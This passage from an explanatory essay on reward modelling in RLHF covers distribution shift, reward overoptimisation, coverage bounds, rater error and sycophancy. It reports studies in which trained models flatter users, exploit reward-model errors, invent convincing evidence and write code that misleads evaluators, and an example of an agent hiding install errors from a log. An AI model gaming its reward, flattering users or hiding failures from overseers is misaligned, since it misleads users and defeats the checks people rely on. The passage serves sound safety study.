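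Two mistakes by Ouyang and colleagues' largest model illustrate the two conditions. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model replied that there were many theories and attributed some of them to experts. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it did so because few training prompts contained a false premise, which would be a fault in the data. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. They suspect the feedback caused this mistake, because they had asked raters to reward humility about what one knows, and the raters may have rewarded hedging as a result.

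They did not test either explanation, but they believed that collecting prompts designed to expose the model's weaknesses could greatly reduce both faults. That is a natural remedy for the fault in the socks example, but it would help with the pumpkin example only if raters also began to mark down unnecessary hedging.

In the same study, raters put helpfulness to the user first during training, even if the request was harmful. In the final evaluation, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". Even if the same people did both jobs, the training feedback would reflect different priorities from those used to judge the results.

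Improving the feedback can also make the data worse. Christiano and colleagues dropped pairs that contractors said they could not compare. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to skip very unclear prompts and, generally, prompts that required expertise the raters lacked. Both rules keep guesses out of the training set, but they also remove some of the hardest cases, which users will keep sending.

### Where the parallel with intuition is loose

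Greene describes one trainer and one learner. Reward modelling has two learners, because the raters train the reward model, which then trains the policy. A reward model trained without any examples of false premises has bad data. If it then rewards nonsense about socks, the policy has a bad trainer, however varied the policy's own prompts are.

The target cases also change during training. Most of the comparisons in the 2022 study involved outputs from models that had only learned to imitate good answers. As the policy learns what scores well, its outputs change, and the reward model has to judge the new ones. The policy's own learning causes this change, whereas in Greene's maze the cheese may move, but not because the rat has learned the way to it.

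Raters seldom see what happens when someone acts on an answer. The rater who chose cold water over bleach never saw the jumper, so her feedback is closer to a group's approval than to a fisher's catch. If she wrongly believed that bleach was safe for wool, she would not see the ruined jumper and learn of her mistake.

A reward model does not learn in a purely model-free way, because it starts as a language model that has already learned a great deal from text. It may therefore handle an unfamiliar case better than a rat relying on one stored value could. But when developers keep the reward model fixed while the policy trains, it is as inflexible as an intuition at the moment of use. A person can stop and reason about a feeling they distrust, while a standard reward model only outputs a score. An AI judge that writes out an explanation before scoring may come somewhat closer to deliberation.

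### A test that misses both problems

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out of training. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by customer, so no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. This prevents a model from passing by memorising particular prompts, but it does not show how well the model will do with a different mix of prompts or a different standard of quality.

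Consider an invented reward model that gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether output A is better than output B. The pairs are either everyday or unusual:

| Kind of pair | Share of training | Share of use | Error against raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 95% | 60% | 4% |
| Unusual | 5% | 40% | 30% |

On a test drawn like the training set, the model's ranking differs from the raters' on 5.3% of pairs (0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 30%). In use, it differs from the ranking the same raters would give on 14.4% of pairs (0.60 × 4% + 0.40 × 30%). Since the model is the same in both cases, the rise comes entirely from distribution shift, a difference between the mix of training cases and the mix of target cases.

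Now suppose the raters disagree with the final judges on 10% of pairs, independently of the kind of pair and of the model's own errors. By the final judges' standard, the model is wrong when it agrees with a mistaken rater, which happens on 85.6% × 10%, or about 8.6%, of pairs, and when it disagrees with a correct rater, which happens on 14.4% × 90%, or about 13.0%. The true error in use is therefore about 21.5%. Adding 14.4% and 10% would overstate the error because there are only two possible verdicts, so a model that disagrees with a mistaken rater is right.

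The original test still shows 5.3%, since its pairs and answers come from the same sources as the training set. A fresh sample of pairs from real use, marked by the same raters, would reveal the 14.4%. Developers would need the final judges' verdicts on that sample to find the 21.5%.

### The two conditions in a theorem

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a general limit on how much worse a learned rule can do in use than in training. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the email of existing users and then has to sort a new user's email. Their first theorem can be written as

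ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d₁(D_S, D_T) + min{ E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T| }

The learned rule is h, S is the source of the training cases, and T is the target, where the rule is used. D_S and D_T are the mixes of cases in the source and target. For a reward model, f_S gives the raters' verdicts and f_T the final judges'. The error ε_S(h) is how often the rule disagrees with the raters on cases drawn from D_S, and ε_T(h) is how often it disagrees with the final judges on cases drawn from D_T. The distance d₁ measures how much the two mixes differ, and the last term is how often the raters and final judges disagree, on whichever mix gives the lower rate.

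Each of Greene's conditions corresponds to a term in the bound. The distance is small if the training cases are representative, and the disagreement is small if the trainer shares the final judges' values. When both terms are zero, the error in use cannot exceed the error on the source cases.

The proof makes two changes, one at a time. The first step keeps the raters as the standard and switches from the training mix to the mix in use. In the example, the share of unusual pairs rises by 35 percentage points, so the error can rise by at most 35 points, which would happen if the model got every unusual pair wrong and every everyday pair right. It rises by 0.35 × (30% − 4%), or 9.1 points. The second step keeps the mix in use and switches from the raters to the final judges. They disagree on 10% of pairs, so the error can rise by at most 10 points, and it rises by about 7.1. The two changes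 can also be made in the opposite order, which is why the theorem can use the smaller of the two averages.

If the pairs within each kind are alike in training and use, the limit is 5.3 + 35 + 10, or 50.3%. Tian (2024) states the theorem in this form. Ben-David and colleagues define d₁ as twice the largest difference between the mixes, so their version gives 85.3%. Both figures are far above the true 21.5% because the limit must hold even for the worst possible rule.

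A large distance therefore doesn't prove that a reward model will fail. If the invented model erred on 4% of each kind of pair, changing the mix wouldn't change its error rate. The distance also counts differences that have nothing to do with quality. If every training prompt used American spelling and every prompt in use contained a British spelling, d₁ would take its maximum value, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Greene sets a looser condition, asking only for cases that are "sufficiently representative".

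Ben-David and colleagues call d₁ too strict and say that nobody can estimate it accurately from a limited sample without further assumptions. They replace it with narrower distances that count only differences a given class of rules can detect. To estimate one of these, developers can train a classifier to predict whether a pair came from training or from use. In the example, the classifier does best by labeling everyday pairs "training" and unusual ones "use". It then mislabels about 5% of the training pairs and 60% of the pairs in use. The distance is 2 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.60), or 0.70, the same as d₁ here because the classifier can detect the only difference between the mixes.

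This estimate needs no verdicts, so developers can look for a gap in the data using only samples of prompts and outputs. They can't use those samples alone to measure the disagreement between raters and final judges. Ben-David and colleagues expect this disagreement to be small in practice, which is reasonable for spam because most users agree on what it is. For a reward model that ranks answers about abortion or immigration, developers would have to ask the final judges.

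## What happens when a reward model judges outputs unlike its training cases?

In the example of the everyday and unusual pairs, the mix of cases changed because users sent more unusual questions, not because they were looking for the reward model's mistakes. Training a policy also changes the mix, but it does so by making high-scoring outputs more common, including those that score highly by mistake.

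Suppose a language model writes advice about getting wine out of wool. One answer in a thousand gives bad advice and includes a false claim that the writer has tested it on hundreds of jumpers. Because of this claim, the reward model scores these answers above all others. If users see a single answer per question, they get the bad advice 0.1% of the time. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to each question and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The user then gets bad advice whenever at least one of the n answers includes the false claim. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1.6% for 16 answers, 9.5% for 100, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000. Neither model changes, so the increase comes entirely from sampling more answers.

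Reinforcement learning can find the same mistake gradually. If the policy happens to make the false claim, the high score makes it more likely to do so again, which gives the algorithm more examples to reinforce.

In passive distribution shift, the mix of questions changes for outside reasons, not through a search for high-scoring outputs, so developers can estimate the new error rate from a fair sample of the new questions. A sample taken before a policy trains goes out of date, because training makes outputs that the reward model overrates more common and removes those it underrates. Errors that cancel out in a test therefore no longer cancel out after training.

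Some people also search for the errors in human intuitions. The prosecutor looked for the jurors' prejudices in order to use them. A philosopher who invents a case to make consequentialism look wrong is searching too, so the footbridge case is not a random example of a situation involving violence.

### An experiment with an artificial judge

Measuring this effect requires comparing scores with true quality for a very large number of outputs, and human judgments are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a large "gold" reward model from the study by Ouyang and colleagues. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest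 to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected outputs that scored well with a proxy, or trained a model to produce such outputs, and scored the results with the gold model.

In this design, the gold model supplies the feedback and scores the final outputs, so the feedback and the final scores follow exactly the same standard, and no rater makes careless mistakes. Any error in a proxy therefore comes from how it learned from a limited set of cases. Even so, as optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

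Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average over the new policy's outputs of log(π/π₀), the same quantity that appears in the penalty for drift. In best-of-n sampling it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score over the starting policy closely follows

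R = d(α − βd)

The researchers estimate the positive numbers α and β from the data. When d is small, R is roughly αd, so quality rises steadily. The loss, βd², grows faster than the gain and eventually overtakes it. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at

d = α/(2β)

The gain at this peak is α²/(4β). It falls back to zero at twice the peak's distance, and beyond that the policy is worse than the one the developers started with.

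With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of about 22,000 answers gives d = 3 and a gain of only 0.75, about the same as picking the best of six.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they found a different curve, R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain, so the same KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

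The experiment also tested the penalty for drift, which made training settle earlier. But a policy at a given distance had the same gold score with or without the penalty, so in this setup it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

### What size and data changed

Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached higher gold scores. If β halves and α stays the same, both the distance to the peak and the gain at the peak double.

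More comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons did not improve it at all.

Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is weak evidence that more capable policies are safe to optimise, since it comes from only two sizes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites the result alongside a study of misspecified rewards in which more capable agents often achieved higher proxy reward and lower true reward. Gao and colleagues also caution that their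 models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and that their curves may not hold for models that can.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the scores cannot explain the fall in true quality. Suppose each score is an output's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An output that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better than average, with the other point due to error. Developers who trust the score will overestimate its quality, but choosing a higher-scoring output still gives them a better one on average.

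Quality can fall only if the link between score and quality changes, which Gao and colleagues think happens when optimisation pushes outputs beyond the range of the training cases. For example, if all the training answers have between 50 and 200 words, and raters prefer the longer ones because they contain more information, a reward model could learn that longer is better. That rule works for every training case, but it also gives a high score to an 800-word answer that repeats itself, which the raters would have marked down if they had seen it.

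The example resembles something the researchers had observed in other experiments with the same kind of system, where optimised policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better. But the main experiment did not isolate length, or any other feature, as the cause of the fall in quality. Gao and colleagues expect that the change in range explains it.

### Later experiments

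The gold model in this experiment was itself a reward model, so it might have shared mistakes with the proxies. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, tested best-of-n sampling on school mathematics problems, where outputs can be checked against a correct answer. Accuracy still rose and then fell as n grew, while the reward model's score stayed high.

Overoptimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same inverted U in methods of this kind. A model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), calls the pattern remarkably consistent across training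 methods and model sizes.

Gao and colleagues had found no neat formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one after repeating the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then had each one choose among as many as 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gain that a proxy reached, at its best value of n, closely followed

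a + b√(log M)

where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. This means that more data helps very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. The slow growth is more certain than the exact formula, since log M without the square root fitted the smallest proxy almost as well.

Aouad and colleagues also derive how far developers should optimise. In their theory, the best possible gain is proportional to the square root of the permitted KL divergence or of roughly log M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. The permitted divergence should therefore grow in step with log M. In best-of-n sampling, the divergence is about log n − 1, so developers with ten times as many comparisons can justify choosing among about ten times as many answers. They risk overoptimisation if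 they use more answers than that, and they lose some of the improvement their data could support if they use fewer.

The theory assumes that a comparison provides information only about the answers being compared. A real reward model can generalise to new answers, so the theory may underestimate how much the model learns from each comparison. The experiments used a model in place of people and selected from existing answers without training a policy. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and policy training to future work.

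### How much do the training cases have to cover?

Theorists make Greene's first condition more exact with the idea of coverage. For each output y to a prompt x, they compare how likely the new policy is to produce it with how likely it was under μ, the process that produced the training outputs:

π(y given x) / μ(y given x)

A ratio of 1,000 means the policy produces an output 1,000 times as often as the training process did. In the wine example, suppose the training answers came from the original language model and the new policy always makes the false claim. The ratio for those answers is 1,000, and the KL divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9. Best-of-n sampling reaches the same divergence when it chooses among about 2,700 answers, so a policy can be wrong every time without diverging more from the original model than it would under ordinary optimisation.

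Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, distinguish two coverage conditions. One of them, global coverage, requires a fixed number C such that no possible policy makes any answer more than C times as likely as it was originally. One possible policy always gives the rarest answer, so C must be at least 1 divided by that answer's original probability. Even ten-word answers from a vocabulary of 1,000 words allow 10³⁰ combinations, at least one of which has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ or less. C must then be at least 10³⁰, and a guarantee that allows errors to grow that much is useless.

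Local coverage requires a limit on the ratio only for policies within a set KL divergence of the starting policy. Song and colleagues prove that this is enough for reinforcement learning that keeps sampling from the policy and controls its drift. DPO needs global coverage because it learns from a fixed set of comparisons without sampling from the policy as it changes, so it can shift probability to answers that nobody compared. Local coverage is easier to satisfy but can still fail in practice, because the largest ratio can grow exponentially with the permitted divergence. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that a fixed dataset can hardly be expected to provide enough coverage for the most advanced models, which is one reason to collect new comparisons during training.

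For this coverage guarantee, the training cases are representative if the policy does not often produce outputs that were very rare in training. They need not contain each kind of output in the same proportion as the target cases, and extra kinds that the policy never produces do not weaken the guarantee. The distance d₁ in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem is symmetric, so it would still count those extra kinds as a difference.

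### Why a low average error is not enough

A reward model can be very accurate on average and still give developers no way to find the best policy. Suppose nearly all answers have a true quality of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. Two other kinds of answer each occur once in a thousand. One has a true quality of 1 and the other 0, but the reward model scores both 0.5. Its average squared error is only 2 × 0.001 × 0.25, or 0.0005.

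A policy that always gave the excellent kind would achieve a quality of 1. But the scores would be the same if the two kinds swapped places, so no method that relies on the scores can determine which kind to choose. Such a method can guarantee a quality of no more than 0.5, however much computing power it uses.

Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the starting policy's outputs, and let C be the average coverage ratio for a better policy that developers would like to match. For any method of choosing outputs, there are cases in which its result falls short of that better policy by at least

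¼√(C × ε²)

With C = 1,000 and ε² = 0.0005, the shortfall is at least 0.18. The example's shortfall of 0.5 is consistent with this bound, which is only a minimum. If the error were a hundred times smaller, the bound would be ten times smaller, but it would return to 0.18 if the policy's outputs were also a hundred times rarer in training.

This worst-case result shows that a low average error is no guarantee, but not that a particular reward model will fail. If good outputs share features that the model has learned to recognise, it may score them correctly even though they were rare in training. Song and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, training can even lead a policy to the best answers when the dataset contains only worse ones. Experiments are needed to determine whether real reward models generalise well enough.

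### Rewording the same answer

One simple test is to change how an answer looks without changing which answer is better. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such changes to RewardBench, a widely used test on which the best reward models choose the better of two answers at least 95% of the time. The changes include paraphrasing, adding typing errors, putting quotation marks around everything and renaming variables in code. A rater should prefer the same answer before and after, so a reward model that changes its preference has most likely learned something irrelevant from its training cases.

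In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under a heading that reads "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from more than 95% to 73%. Some of its original success had come from recognising the box rather than judging the mathematics.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model of their own by a standard method and averaged its results over the changes:

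| Kind of task | Original accuracy | After the changes | Drop from paraphrasing alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 |
| Coding and mathematics | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the reward model kept little of its skill on difficult chat. These averages include some deliberately misleading changes, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of correct code and "good" to every line of faulty code. Paraphrasing is closer to the variation a reward model handles in ordinary use, and it reduced accuracy less, except on safety tasks. Some of the automatic changes may also have altered the meaning slightly, in which case a different verdict would be reasonable.

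Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores reduced its drop in accuracy on ordinary chat from 15.3 points to 7.9. The training also helped with changes that were not paraphrases, which suggests that the model had learned to rely less on surface features in general. But its accuracy on the original chat answers fell by about three points.

### Length and style

Wu and colleagues note that raters can favour longer answers in preference data. A reward model may learn this pattern for either of two reasons. Longer answers may really have been better in the training cases, and the model extends the pattern too far. Or length may accompany something else raters value, such as information, and the model rewards the length itself. In the second case, a policy can raise its score by adding words without adding information, even within the normal range of lengths.

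Researchers have to vary style and content separately to tell these apart from a preference that raters actually hold. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) surveys reward-model tests, including RM-Bench, which checks whether a reward model detects small changes in content and is not swayed by differences in style. But the trainer is at fault if the raters themselves prefer a longer, less accurate answer.

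### Do better test scores lead to better policies?

High scores on RewardBench turned out to be a poor guide for choosing a reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top models, higher scores went with worse results after policy training.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to the RewardBench test of reward models. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which came from real users and had not appeared in earlier tests. The reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original. The best model scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on prompts with a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter u.

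Unfamiliar prompts explain only part of that drop. A model that prefers the right answer to a single wrong one 95% of the time would prefer it to all three wrong ones about 86% of the time if its mistakes were independent (0.95³). The change from two answers to four could therefore account for nearly half of a 20-point drop.

Across 113 reward models, scores on the new test had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling, where the reward model picks the best of 16 existing answers. But when Malik and colleagues used 17 of the models to train a policy by reinforcement learning, models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar results. The policy performed significantly worse when the reward model had started from a different language model than the policy, or had learned from different prompts than those in the policy's training. In these cases, some of the highest-scoring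 reward models failed to improve the policy at all.

Each policy produces different outputs for a reward model to judge, so the same reward model can be accurate for one policy and inaccurate for another. A general test uses outputs from many language models, so it cannot show how a reward model will judge one policy's outputs after training has changed them.

Reasoning before scoring does not necessarily make a reward model safer. Wu and colleagues found similar drops in AI judges and standard reward models, although the judges chose an answer directly, without writing an explanation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that judges with greater reasoning ability are not necessarily more resistant to overoptimisation. Reasoning helps only if the judge detects that a case is unusual and applies more suitable criteria.

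All of these experiments scored single answers. Aouad and colleagues expect overoptimisation to get worse with AI agents that work on long tasks, though they did not test any. A long task gives the agent more opportunities to find a mistake in the reward model. If one action in a thousand earns an undeserved high score, an agent that takes 200 independent actions has an 18% chance of taking at least one such action. Reinforcement learning can then make that action more common.

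## What does a reward model learn when raters make mistakes?

A rater who believes that bleach is safe for wool will pick an answer that would ruin a jumper, even though she wants to protect it as much as its owner does. Greene's second condition concerns the feedback a trainer gives, so she is a bad trainer despite her good values. The harm such raters do depends mainly on whether their mistakes follow a pattern.

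### Random mistakes

Suppose an attentive rater would prefer output A to output B with probability P, and a slip of attention reverses any choice with probability η, whatever the outputs contain. Developers then record a preference for A in two situations: the rater prefers A and doesn't slip, or she prefers B and does. The recorded preference is

(1 − η)P + η(1 − P) = η + (1 − 2η)P

If η is 0.1, a true preference of 88% becomes 80%, and a preference of 50% stays at 50%. As long as η is below one half, most recorded choices still favour the output that attentive raters favour.

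Rater mistakes shrink the gaps between scores, however. A lead of 2, which corresponds to a preference of 88%, falls to about 1.4, which corresponds to 80%. A lead of 5 falls to 2.1. If raters compare two outputs directly, the lead between them can't exceed 2.2, because the recorded preference never rises above 90%.

If raters compare every pair of outputs equally often, the scores stay in the right order, since a better output still wins more comparisons. The order can change if raters compare some pairs more often than others. Suppose outputs A, B, C and D have true scores of 5, 4, 2 and 0, and raters only compare A with D, B with C, and C with D. A's lead over D shrinks from 5 to 2.1. B's lead over C and C's lead over D each shrink from 2 to 1.4, which puts B 2.8 above D and therefore above A. Developers who know η can prevent this by including it in the formula.

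Random mistakes also mean that training needs more data. If η is the probability that a mistake flips a rater's choice, developers need about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many comparisons to be equally sure which of two closely matched outputs is better. That is 1.6 times as many when η is 0.1, four times when it is 0.25 and 25 times when it is 0.4. With enough data, a reward model can still become more accurate than the raters who trained it.

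### Mistakes with a pattern

If 60% of raters believe that bleach is safe, the reward model learns that people prefer the answer that calls it safe, and more comparisons only measure that false belief more precisely. Taking a majority vote of five independent raters makes the error more likely, because if each has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

Raters may also share mistakes because they work under the same conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a 2026 paper on how raters' working conditions affect their choices, points out that checking whether raters agree does not remove this kind of bias. A held-out test marked by the same raters does not reveal it.

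### Agreeing with the user

The most studied pattern is sycophancy, in which an AI system tells users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had collected from paid raters. A language model described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and the researchers used these to predict the raters' choices. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

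That analysis cannot show whether the raters mistook agreeable answers for accurate ones or just liked them better, which would be a difference in values rather than a mistake. A second experiment comes closer to isolating mistakes. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and generated persuasive answers that endorsed them. Crowd-workers who could not look anything up chose between these and answers that explained the error. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The workers were not the users whose beliefs the answers flattered, so vanity is unlikely to explain why they sometimes chose the false answer.

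The reward model Anthropic used to train its assistant Claude 2 made similar mistakes. It scored the persuasive false answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time.

Optimising against this reward model did not always increase sycophancy. In one test, using it to choose the best of up to 32 answers made a language model less likely to repeat users' mistakes. Reinforcement learning increased some forms of sycophancy, but the system was sycophantic before it began, so the earlier training probably contributed too.

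Newer evidence suggests that raters only weakly prefer answers that agree with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human comparisons between pairs of answers. For each pair, an AI grader judged which answer agreed more with the user and whether the user's claim was sound. The gap below is the percentage of pairs in which raters preferred the answer that agreed more, minus the percentage in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

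| Source of comparisons | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid raters | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, raters in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appears in cases where agreeing is correct. The exception is Chatbot Arena, whose users favoured answers that endorsed mistaken moral claims, while raters in the Community Alignment project slightly disfavoured them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the result depends on who the raters are, what they see and what they are instructed to do. The AI grader can also make mistakes, though it matched the majority verdict of three researchers on 92% of test items.

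These results also suggest how a reward model could become sycophantic even if raters make no mistakes. For example, raters might always prefer agreement with true claims and correction of false ones, in a dataset where 90% of users' claims are true. Agreement would then be preferred 90% of the time, so a reward model that cannot tell which claims are true would learn to favour it even when the user is wrong.

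### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Even a weak preference for agreement can have a large effect on the policy. Ouyang and colleagues' method maximises the score minus a penalty for drift. Under the policy that does this best, each output's probability is its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the score and β is the weight of the penalty, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

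Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, which gives it a lead of 0.2. Let β be 0.1, and suppose the starting model endorses a user's false claim in 20% of its answers. The odds of endorsement start at 0.25 and rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, to 1.85. The trained policy therefore endorses the claim 65% of the time.

This calculation assumes that agreeing answers are otherwise no better or worse than the others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a theoretical paper from 2026, proves more generally that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring answers. The same reward model could therefore make one policy more sycophantic and leave another almost unchanged.

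### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

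The new feedback appeared to meet both of Greene's conditions unusually well, because the training cases were real conversations and the raters were the users themselves. But a user who presses thumbs-up judges one reply as she reads it. If the reply encourages her to resign in anger, she finds out only later whether that was good advice, and her thumbs-up stays in the data even if the advice was bad. In an earlier statement, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

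The checks before release had the same weakness. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and the automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

The thumbs data did not necessarily cause the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer information, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Still, the case shows that immediate approval can be a poor guide to what the same people, or the company serving them, will think a few days later.

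### Advice to do nothing

Moral advice is harder to check than factual claims because people disagree about which answers are mistaken. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) examines omission bias, the tendency to prefer harmful inaction to an action that does equal or less harm. Its first study compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, some setting self-interest against the common good and others setting a moral rule against a weighing of good and bad consequences. On the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction and showed a stronger omission bias than the human participants.

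If raters have a mild omission bias, a reward model could learn it as a value, and training could then strengthen the bias the way it strengthens agreement. But a difference between people and finished chatbots could also come from the text the models first learned from. To find out what chat fine-tuning contributes, researchers have to compare the same model before and after it.

It is also debatable whether omission bias is a mistake, since many deontologists think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. In a second study, the models other than GPT-4o showed another bias that is harder to defend, a tendency to answer "no" however the question was worded. If a user had discovered a colleague's fraud, such a model might answer "no" both to "Should I report it?" and to "Should I keep quiet?". The human participants did not have this bias, so the models probably didn't learn it from people's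 moral judgments. Raters might have encouraged it indirectly, for example by rewarding cautious replies, but that is a guess.

### When training makes raters less accurate

So far, we have treated the raters' error rate as fixed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that it can rise as the policy learns. They trained small language models on two tasks whose answers they could check. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve a difficult problem.

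The researchers then asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training, without saying which were which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
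|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on this task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training, so almost all of the extra approval was undeserved. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than a coin toss. Random carelessness could not have produced that result, because it would only have brought them closer to 50%.

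Evaluators found the trained reading model's invented evidence more convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The starting model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, which made its errors easy to catch. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests but failed more thorough ones. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not become lazy.

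One group's choices had trained the reward models, and a different group judged the reading answers. The policy had therefore learned arguments that also worked on people outside the first group, which suggests that different people share the same weaknesses. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models' accuracy improved and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the faulty reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

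The programming result is less direct evidence about human feedback. The researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, imitating how people had checked code in a pilot study. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. The time limits also matter, because people without a deadline had supplied the correct answers for the reading task. The results apply to raters who have to judge hard work quickly, which is a common way to collect feedback.

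### Raters who see only part of what happened

A careful rater with unlimited time can still misjudge an AI system's behaviour if she doesn't see everything it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI agent that installs software while a rater reads only a log. The agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log shows nothing about the installation, the rater cannot tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the failure.

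In their theory, the rater has a belief B about what happened, given what she observed. She scores an observation o by the average value of the possible histories s:

score(o) = Σ B(s given o) × G(s)

G is the true value of a history. The rater has the right values and reasons sensibly from what she sees, but the policy learns to maximise her score rather than G.

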